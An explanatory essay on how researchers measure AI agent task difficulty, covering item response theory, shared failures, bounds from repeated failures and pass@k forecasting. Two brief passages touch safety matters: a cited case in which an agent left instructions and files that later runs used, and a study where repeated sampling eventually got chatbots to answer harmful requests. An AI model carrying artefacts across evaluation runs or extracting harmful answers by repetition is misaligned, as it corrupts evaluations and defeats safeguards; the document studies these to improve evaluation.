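Nobody can list every state of a large software project, so researchers look for visible features that correlate with failure. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks that a single agent had attempted an average of about five times each. They trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. Given one task the agent had solved and one it never had, the model rated the solved task as easier 86% of the time.

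Features of the reference fix alone gave 85%, and features of the project's files alone, such as their number and folder structure, gave 84%. The wording of the task gave only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest single predictors were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places.

The result for project files may be inflated. Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random, so tasks from the same project could appear in both the training and test sets. The model could then have used file counts partly to identify the project and predict from the agent's success rate there. The weak result for wording covers only features such as sentence length and the number of pronouns, which wouldn't reveal that a description leaves out a function name the tests require.

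Other work supports the idea that scattered fixes are harder. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that agents were less likely to repair a bug when the separate edits in its fix differed more and were further apart. *OmniCode* (2026) used a score that combines the number of files, separate edits and lines in a fix. The score ranked C++ tasks as hardest, then Java, then Python, in line with agents' results, though three languages are too few to prove much.

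*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large code reorganisations, offers a possible reason. The reference solution changes about 20 files or fewer in 90% of its tasks, while 90% of the agents' solutions change about 10 or fewer. The two agents examined often found and edited the central files but stopped before making the same change everywhere else it was needed.

### Large but easy, small but hard

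A huge number of possibilities matters much less to an agent that works out the rules. The later levels of ls20 had too many positions for the search program. GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of such games in a compact notation of its own and planned from them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a harness that preserved its reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

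An agent can also fail repeatedly in a tiny environment. In a warehouse of four by four squares with one crate and one marked square, there are only 240 ways to place the robot and the crate, and a person would probably push the crate onto the marked square in seconds. But an agent that thinks the robot itself should stand on the marked square will go there and fail in all 64 attempts, which is worse than a random player would do.

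In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software tasks, and found 55 tasks that none of them solved. Twelve of these need a change of at most ten lines in a single file, and human reviewers had estimated that each would take less than an hour. These fixes were about the same size as those in 25 tasks that every agent solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases, but in 10 of them, according to the researchers, it misjudged where in the program the fix belonged or how far it should reach.

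One of the 12 involves matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, it doubles a figure's resolution setting internally. When a user saves the figure and reopens it, the library doubles the setting again, so 200 becomes 400 and then 800. The reference fix adds three lines to the code that saves the figure. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

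Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute most of the 12 failures to poor judgement about how software fits together. But they had only one attempt per agent, and the tasks come from the unsolved part of a benchmark where OpenAI found many faulty tests. A flawed task may explain another of the 12 failures, from the web framework Django, where the best agent applied the fix that the bug report suggested, while the reference solution redesigned the code.

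## Measuring difficulty from which agents succeed

Few benchmarks come with a complete list of states or a panel of human players, but nearly all have a record of which agents passed which environments. Item response theory uses that record to rate each environment's difficulty. The method comes from exam research, where it can compare students who answered different questions, and here it treats agents as the students and environments as the questions.

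### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Suppose three agents have tried some of four warehouse puzzles, once each, and earlier results put their abilities at 0, 1 and 2.

| Agent | Ability | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 | Warehouse 3 | Warehouse 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | fail | not tried | fail | fail |
| B | 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C | 2 | not tried | pass | pass | fail |
| Estimated difficulty | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | no finite value |

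Warehouses 1 and 2 both have a failure rate of 50%. Warehouse 2 is probably harder, though, because it defeated a better agent. The simplest version of item response theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, allows for this by putting agents and environments on the same scale:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With one point more ability it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two points more, 88%. The difficulties in the bottom row are the values that make the recorded results most probable (maximum-likelihood estimates). Warehouse 1 gets 0.5, halfway between the abilities of the agent that failed and the one that passed. In practice, nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so the software estimates them together with the difficulties.

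If every agent tries every environment equally often, this formula ranks the environments in the same order as their failure rates, but it also predicts how often a given group of agents should all fail. Suppose the true difficulty of warehouse 4 is 3. Agent A then has a 4.7% chance of success, B has 11.9% and C has 26.9%. The chance that all three fail is 0.953 × 0.881 × 0.731, or about 61%. Agents can therefore fail the same environment without any special obstacle that stops them all.

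In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to 250 security tasks. Each task is a real software project with planted vulnerabilities, which the agent has to find and repair without hints about what or where they are. Eleven agents each made four attempts at every task, with an hour for each. The fit placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent, giving that agent less than an even chance on each of them. The count is uncertain, since refits to resampled results ranged from 48 to 78. Every attempt by every agent failed on only 20 tasks, so 46 of the 66 were solved at least once.

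Some of those 20 may be tasks that these agents can occasionally solve. On a task of median difficulty, the fit predicts a success rate of 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. On a much harder task that the top four would solve 5% of the time, it predicts 2.4% for the next two and 1.1% for the other five. The chance that all 44 attempts at such a task would fail is about 29%.

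### Environments that no agent has solved

The table gives no difficulty estimate for Warehouse 4 because its three failures become more probable as the assumed difficulty rises, from 61% at a difficulty of 3 to 93% at 5 and 99.95% at 10. A higher difficulty always fits slightly better, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

To get a number, researchers add a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the results about how difficulties are spread. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With that prior and the abilities above, the most probable difficulty for warehouse 4 is 1.3, but with a standard deviation of 3 it is 3.2. The choice of standard deviation matters because a difficulty of 1.3 would give agent C a 67% chance of solving a puzzle that none of the agents has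 solved.

More failures raise the estimated difficulty, so an unsolved environment looks harder if agents have tried it more often. If the same agents try several environments equally often and never solve any, the one-parameter formula gives all of those environments the same difficulty. Yet one might be slightly too hard for the best agent, another far out of reach, and a third broken because a crate starts in a corner.

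Researchers differ in how they handle tasks that agents always or never solved. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues mark them with hollow circles on their chart. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) leave out unsolved tasks when they compare difficulties across four benchmarks. Sometimes the hardest environments are missing from the data altogether. Stanford's AIMS lab fitted the one-parameter formula to five models' results on the public levels of *ARC-AGI-3*. The 25 public games have 183 levels, but no model reached 66 of them, so the fit covers only the other 117.

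Gaps in difficulty between tasks can also make failures look like a barrier. Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescaled each set to run from 0 to 1. In a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the five widest gaps between neighbouring tasks covered 47% of that range. An agent can improve a great deal inside such a gap without passing any new tasks, so it may be close to solving the next task despite a row of failures just above the last one it solved. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a gap can remain undetectable however many times the agent repeats the same tasks, and only new tasks of intermediate difficulty would reveal it.

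### Discrimination, guessing and a ceiling

The one-parameter formula assumes that success depends on ability in the same way everywhere and that a good enough agent will almost always succeed. The four-parameter version drops both assumptions:

success probability = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The *discrimination* a sets how sharply success depends on ability. With c at 0 and d at 1, an agent whose ability is one point above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time if a is 3, but only 57% if a is 0.3. The *guessing rate* c is the chance that a very weak agent passes. It would be about 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

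The *feasibility ceiling* d is the success rate of an agent with unlimited ability. Suppose the warehouse grader requires crate 1 on square 1 and crate 2 on square 2, but the task doesn't state this. A perfect agent that assigns crates to squares at random would pass once in 30 attempts on average, so d is about 0.03. If a crate starts in a corner, d is 0.

In principle, the ceiling separates broken environments from hard ones, because success rates in a broken environment level off early instead of continuing to rise as agents get better. Detecting this takes many attempts by agents whose ability is well above the environment's difficulty. If an environment has no recorded success, a low ceiling and a very high difficulty fit the results equally well, so the choice between them again depends on the prior.

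In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use all four parameters and add an AI-written summary of each attempt, covering what the agent looked at, what it edited and the path it took. They use the summary to adjust the discrimination and difficulty for that agent on that task, but not the guessing rate or ceiling, which they treat as properties of the task and the harness.

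They wanted to make benchmarks cheaper to run. They tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench, with between 14 and 70 agents on each. From a new agent's results on 10% of the tasks, it predicted the full score with an average error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the best of seven earlier methods. Much of the gain came from choosing tasks across the whole range of difficulty. The error rose to 17.6 points when they instead picked the tasks that the formula rated most informative, but only to 5.4 when they removed the summaries from the selection step. These tests concern scores and rankings, so they don't show whether the tasks with low ceilings were broken.

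Extra parameters also need more data than most benchmarks have. Sun and colleagues compared the one-parameter formula with a version that adds discrimination, using a measure that penalises complexity. The simpler formula scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the larger version fitted better but its estimates were unreliable. They also tried giving each agent two or three separate abilities, but most of those fits did not reach stable values. The data for 21 of the benchmarks came from just 12 language models, so these results don't show that agents differ in only one ability.

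### Looking for failures that agents share

Difficulty ratings are also the starting point for *consistent-failure analysis*, which looks for patterns in failures across many agents and environments. It begins by listing the environments that every agent fails and, separately, those that strong agents fail but weaker ones pass. The second list can include tasks that a newer model fails but its predecessor solved.

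By chance alone, a weaker agent will sometimes succeed in an environment where a stronger one fails. If an environment has a difficulty of 1, an agent with an ability of 2 fails 27% of the time, and an agent with an ability of 0 succeeds 27% of the time. Both happen in about 7% of cases. On GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the stronger of two agents did worse in 25% of comparisons on single tasks. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so luck probably explains a good part of these reversals.

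Differences in which tasks agents solve are more convincing when each agent attempts each task several times. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Their average success rates were only three points apart. A single ability score for each agent can't show that they are good at somewhat different things.

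The next step is to group the environments by the skill they require. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort their tasks into ten classes of security weakness. The best repair rate on cryptography and secrets was 79.5%, while no agent exceeded 58.3% on trust boundaries and request handling. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) applies the one-parameter formula to 12 models' answers to commonsense questions. Questions with a missing precondition or a plan that didn't suit the surroundings were harder on average than questions about timing, the body or rules.

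Evaluators should assign these groups before looking at the results, because almost any set of failures has something in common if you search long enough. Environments in a group may also have more in common than the skill they test. If one engineer wrote the tests for all the tasks about file permissions, a mistake in those tests could look like a weakness in the agents' handling of permissions.

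The last step is to test whether failures cluster more than ability and difficulty predict. Suppose ten warehouses of difficulty 3 all require the robot to move a crate out of the way temporarily, and agents A, B and C should each fail about six of them. The probability that all three fail all ten is below 1%, so if that happened, the temporary move would be a plausible cause. The difficulty of 3 has to be estimated from other agents' results, because a fit that included these failures would raise the difficulty of all ten warehouses until the pattern no longer looked unusual.

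*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) avoids this problem in a test for language models that judge other models' work. For each pair of models, it measures a task's difficulty by the share of the remaining models that failed. It then compares the pair's shared failures with the number this difficulty predicts, and gives more weight to easy tasks. If two agents each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, they should fail together only 1% of the time, so even a few shared failures suggest a common blind spot. If each succeeds 20% of the time, they should fail together 64% of the time even without one.

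Simply counting shared failures can therefore mislead. The car wash study measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of questions both failed by the number at least one failed. It found the most overlap among weaker open-weight models and concluded that they largely share the same failures. But two models that each fail 80% of questions at random would have an overlap of 67%, while two that each fail 20% at random would have an overlap of 11%. So some of the overlap among weak models comes only from how often they fail.

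*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures how much of the clustering of errors difficulty can explain. Three copies of a language model each interpreted the same teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. For the Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A statistical model that included only ability and shared difficulty predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times. The remaining excess was larger for more accurate language models. Shared errors were 1.66 times as common as the statistical model predicted for Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess.

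Failures can also cluster within a single task. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, grades each task with several checks. Even on easy and intermediate tasks, and after adjustment for difficulty, these checks tended to fail together for top models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *CLASHarness* takes this as a sign that the agent misunderstood the whole task, because isolated mistakes would usually fail one check at a time.

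A shared failure is more informative if the agents also fail at the same point. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) divides tasks into stages and calculates what share of the pairs of failing agents stopped at the same stage. If five agents fail and four of them stop at the same stage, six of the ten pairs match, which gives 0.6. The study also records where failures usually happen in the other tasks, because agents might tend to stop late in any task. Agents may stop at the same stage for different reasons, so someone still has to examine the attempts.

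Agents can also fail the same tasks because they run in the same software. Eight of the 11 agents in *CWE-bench* ran in the same harness, OpenCode. If OpenCode mishandled a certain kind of file, all eight would fail the tasks that depend on such files, and their models would appear to share a weakness.

### Predicting difficulty from a task's features

Item response theory can only rate environments that agents have already tried. Ge and colleagues extend it to new ones by predicting difficulty from the task itself. They first estimate the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks from existing results, then train a linear formula to predict those difficulties from two descriptions of each task. One is a set of ratings by language models of features such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check. The other is a numerical summary of the task and its reference solution, taken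 from a language model's internal activations.

They score their predictions with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table compares their predictions for new tasks with two reference points.

| Benchmark | Every task equally hard | Difficulty predicted from features | Difficulty fitted to actual results |
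|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The scores in the first column are well above 0.5 even though they use no information about the tasks. This is because some agents are much better than others, so a pass usually comes from a better agent than a failure does. Task features close between 30% and 54% of the gap between the first and last columns. Scores were lower on a benchmark not used to fit the method, at best 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO.

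Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, argue that AUC is the wrong measure of difficulty predictions because a method can score well without telling apart tasks in the same benchmark. They collected results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, including coding, web navigation, mathematics and office work. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.81.

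They instead check whether predicted and fitted difficulties put a benchmark's tasks in the same order. For their main new feature, one language model reasons about the task in writing, without attempting it, and the researchers measure how uncertain smaller models are about each next word of that text. With all features combined, the rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it didn't. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The length of the task description alone gave about 0.1.

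A benchmark's designers could use such predictions to choose which new tasks to test first, but the predictions are too weak to explain why every agent fails a particular task. Ge and colleagues also point out that a feature can predict difficulty without causing it. A long reference solution may make a task hard, or it may just be more common in projects that are hard for other reasons.

### What the difficulty number absorbs

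Item response theory calculates difficulty from passes and failures, so anything that causes failures raises it. Krsteski and Meyer list factors that a fitted difficulty may include, such as whether a task is feasible and how strict its grader is. A task with a faulty test can therefore have the same rating as a task that needs a rare skill.

Time limits and refusals can also make a task look harder than the skill it requires. *CWE-bench* graded attempts that reached the one-hour limit on whatever repairs the agent had made by then. It counted an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declined a request, for instance because a safety filter blocked it. Some of the 66 tasks above the strongest agent may therefore need more time, or resemble hacking closely enough to trigger filters. The fit can't distinguish these from tasks that require better security skills.

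Researchers can separate out part of the harness's effect if the record contains the same model in several harnesses. Ge and colleagues split each agent's ability in two:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + harness ability − difficulty)))

This formula predicted the results of new combinations of model and harness well, with an AUC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified. But 46 of the 72 harnesses in the combined data appeared only once, so the fit can't reliably separate the harness's effect from the model's. The formula also assumes that a harness helps or hurts equally on every task. For example, a warehouse harness that deletes old views would do little harm on a small floor but a lot on a large one, and the formula would count some of that extra harm as the difficulty of the large floor. If every agent in the record used that harness, nothing in the results would reveal the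 mistake.

Comparing predicted and fitted difficulty can suggest which tasks to inspect. Krsteski and Meyer tried this on two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The first task's description left out necessary information. Its fitted difficulty was 1.41 standard deviations higher than its features predicted, and agents passed it only 9% of the time. For the second, OpenAI had found signs that models remembered the solution, and the fitted difficulty was 0.56 standard deviations lower than predicted. Both differences are in the expected direction, but two tasks with known problems can't show how often the method would flag a task that has no defect. A task with a sound description and tests would also be harder than its features predict if the harness hid the relevant files from every agent.

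## Repeated attempts and what a run of failures shows

A difficulty rating pools the results of many agents, most of which have tried each environment only a few times. The obvious way to find out whether one agent can solve one environment is to run it repeatedly. If it keeps failing, the evaluator can set an upper limit on its probability of success, but that limit is looser than many people expect.

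### The limit that n failures set

Suppose the warehouse agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long run of failures an unlikely coincidence, so the evaluator can rule out every value of p that makes the run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

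This is roughly 3/n once n is above 20 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | Chance of this run if p is really 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 73% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | practically 0 |

After 64 failures, the evaluator can rule out a success probability of 10%, but not one of 0.5%. Yet an agent with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. To rule out a success probability as low as one in 1,000, the evaluator needs to see about 3,000 failures without a success. Running that many attempts is practical when each one is a short answer, but not when each one takes several hours of work.

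The 5% error rate also applies only to an environment that the evaluator chose before seeing the results. If an agent has a 5% chance in each of 500 environments, it will fail all 64 attempts in about 19 of them, and the bound of 4.6% will be too low for each of them. To be 95% sure that the bounds hold for all 500 environments at once, the evaluator can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/500. The bound after 64 failures then rises to 13%.

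### Sampling until something works

An evaluator can keep running attempts until the agent succeeds, instead of fixing the number in advance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, stop after one or two successes and estimate p as the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They tried this on very small language models that would all score zero on an ordinary test. Some succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

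An estimate of the success rate from a single success is rough. If the first success comes on attempt 200, the estimate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.013% to 1.8%. Some tasks never produce a success, so Hu and colleagues stop at a maximum, such as 100,000 attempts. If all 100,000 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.003%.

Sampling until success can also use up the available attempts on a few hard tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight coding problems and 120 attempts. An agent that finishes each problem before starting the next gets stuck on the third and uses all its remaining attempts there, so it never tries the last five. Meir and colleagues recommend cycling through the problems, one attempt at each, and dropping each problem once the agent solves it. They prove that no other way of dividing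 independent attempts solves more problems on average, because each failure makes it more likely that a problem is hard.

### When attempts are linked

The bound is too low if the attempts tend to fail together. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, describes this with an effective number of independent attempts:

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 0.5, 64 attempts count as only about 14.6 independent ones, and the upper bound after 64 failures rises from 4.6% to 19%. Levi chose this formula as a plausible guess and didn't measure how attempts depend on each other. The formula fits published pass@k curves well, but so does a model with independent attempts at tasks of varying difficulty, so the curve alone can't show whether progress is slow because attempts are alike or because some tasks are very hard.

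Interactive environments have a further problem because the agent changes the world it acts in. Suppose the software returns the warehouse robot to the door after each attempt but doesn't move the crates back. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner on its first attempt and can't get it out, the other 63 attempts can't succeed, so the 64 failures are no more informative than one. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark, avoids this by starting each attempt with a fresh environment and clearing the agent's memory, files and caches. Within an attempt, damaged objects stay damaged and used-up resources stay used up.

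Resetting only the visible part of an environment may not be enough to keep one run from affecting the next. In an experiment in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026), one run sent a request to an outside service to save a value, and the service saved it after a short delay. The next run started with fresh task files but used the same service. In all 150 pairs of runs with a delay, the late change overwrote the second run's value and turned its success into a failure. This never happened when the researchers gave each run separate storage, or waited for the change to finish and then checked the reset.

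The delay also affected the first run's grade. A grader that checked immediately marked all 150 delayed runs as failures, while one that waited marked all 150 as successes. An evaluator could therefore record many failures in a row by an agent that succeeded every time. Casheekar and Tangirala added the delays deliberately, so their counts don't show how common the problem is. They also cite a real case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent left behind instructions and files that later runs found and used.

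Some evaluators deliberately link attempts by letting the agent keep notes on its failures. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request. Each agent had up to six attempts at each of 100 requests. With GPT-5.4 nano, the share of requests solved rose from 39% without notes to 55% with them. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, the share fell from 50% to 46%, and to 39% with a different way of keeping notes.

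Notes can hurt an agent by tying it to a wrong explanation of its first failure. In one case, the agent with notes failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent saw its notes in AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agent failed 58 of 134 tasks on its first attempt. It later solved 33 of those 58 under the best of five settings, and 49 under at least one setting. Some of that gain comes from the larger total number of attempts, but a task that looks impossible under one setting may still be solvable under another.

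The results of repeated attempts also depend on the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers. A run of failures at a low temperature may show only that the model's most likely approach doesn't work.

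### Lucky guesses

Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to succeed by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Picking one of the 30 at random on each attempt gives an 89% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. The model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts, which is weak evidence that it understands probability. With enough attempts, pass@k approaches 100% for any task where p is above zero, and a language model gives almost any output some chance.

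Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.2, model A covers all the tasks and model B covers half. At τ = 0.8, model A covers none and model B still covers half.

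The two measures are related by a formula:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as k grows. At k = 64, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 4.6%. This matches the bound after 64 failures because both come from (1 − p)⁶⁴. Averaged over five kinds of maths problem, the Qwen model's coverage was 15% at τ = 0.2 but only 1% at τ = 0.8.

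A threshold removes lucky guesses, but it also removes rare successes that came from sound reasoning. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school maths problems and found it sound in 96. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 12 cases, excluding one problem with a wrong answer key. Lucky success is also less likely in environments that require many correct actions in a row, such as the later levels of ARC-AGI-3.

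### From one task to a whole benchmark

Benchmarks usually report pass@k as an average over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n recorded ones, are all failures. With one success in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@64 is 32%.

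Estimating p as 1/200 and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ is simpler and gives 27%. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the standard estimate, showed that this simpler method is biased. Overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the result is too low on average. The standard estimate doesn't have this bias, but it works only for k up to n. If an agent never succeeds in n attempts, the estimate is zero for every k in that range.

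Brown and colleagues used this estimate in 2024 to measure how much repeated attempts helped models that are weak by today's standards. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests on a single attempt, but 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. About 11% of those tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results, so repeated attempts could have let some incorrect fixes pass, but removing these tests made little difference to the results.

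Some failures persisted. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training included less code. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at only one of 128 sampled school maths problems, and that problem's answer key was wrong. The researchers released the attempts as *Monkey Business*, and others have since used them to study what can be learned from fewer attempts.

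### How rare successes add up to a power law

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that a task is still unsolved falls from 35% after ten attempts to 0.003% after 100. Brown and colleagues found that, over a whole benchmark, the share of tasks solved at least once rose much more gradually, and kept rising from one attempt to thousands. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to how success probabilities are spread across tasks.

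Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

The average failure rate across tasks is about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Agents solve the easy tasks almost at once, so nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same number.

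Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. The average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the number of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and the converse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means more tasks have p close to zero. Levi fitted a similar model to the results of Brown and colleagues and typically found a b of about 0.35. At that value, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by a factor of only 2.2. Meir and colleagues show that when b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, because a few extremely hard tasks dominate the average.

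Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests that people had repeatedly tried to get chatbots to answer. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as expected. One chatbot, Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate had not followed a power law, answered every request within the allowed attempts. It lacked the group of requests with a tiny success probability that the theory requires for a power law.

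If b stayed at 0.35, more than half the tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would be solved by 10,000. But nobody can measure values of p far below one divided by the number of attempts. Some of the unsolved tasks could have a p of exactly zero, in which case the average success rate would level off below 100%. The curve might look the same up to 10,000 attempts whether or not it levels off later.

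### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Few evaluators can run 10,000 attempts per task, so they often forecast pass@k from a small number. A common method plots the success rate against k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that these forecasts can be very inaccurate, and can even exceed 100%. One reason is that all the plotted points come from the same attempts, so an unlucky sample shifts many of them together.

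Their own method assumes that the success probabilities p follow a Beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. The number of successes on each task then follows a *Beta-Binomial* distribution. The method picks the parameters that make the recorded successes most probable, then forecasts by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve.

Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts at hard tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, or to the least-tried one if several are tied. From an average of one to about 100 attempts per task, they forecast the success rate for up to 1,000 attempts and compared it with the rate in 10,000 real samples. Their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods. On the real data, they couldn't separate the benefit of the extra attempts at hard tasks from the benefit of the Beta-Binomial fit. In simulations,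 the extra attempts helped most when a few tasks were much harder than the rest.

The method assumes that every task has a p above zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That assumption is false if a warehouse crate starts in a corner, which makes the task impossible. The rule for choosing tasks also works badly in this case, because once every other task has been solved at least once, all further attempts go to the impossible one.

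### What extra tasks can't reveal

Forecasts need an assumption like this because a fixed number of attempts per task doesn't fully determine the answer. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. An example with two attempts per task shows why. In pool A, a quarter of the tasks are impossible and the agent solves each of the others two thirds of the time. In pool B, the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the others a third of the time.

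| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no success in two attempts | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tasks with one success | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tasks with two successes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| pass@3 | 72% | 78% |
| pass@10 | 75% | 99% |

Running each task twice gives the same results for both pools, even with a million tasks. But with more attempts, the agent will eventually solve all of pool B and never more than 75% of pool A.

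With two attempts, a task's chance of two successes is p², its chance of exactly one is 2p − 2p², and its chance of none is 1 − 2p + p². The results over many tasks therefore depend only on the average of p and the average of p², which are the same in both pools. The chance of failing three times is 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³, so pass@3 also depends on the average of p³, which differs between the pools and can't be estimated from two attempts per task.

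The same reasoning works for any n. With n attempts per task, we can estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, called the first n *moments* of the distribution. Calculating pass@k requires the first k moments. Adding more tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but it doesn't let us estimate the higher ones. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, there are two distributions that produce identical results over n attempts but have different values of pass@k.

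The results generally allow a range of values for pass@k, but there are exceptions. For example, if the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, every task must have the same p, which determines pass@k for any k.

To see how wide the range can be, Singh and Singh treated the 10,000-sample results as the true success probabilities. They then calculated what someone with only 16 or 64 attempts per task, but an unlimited supply of such tasks, could conclude about the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

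| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
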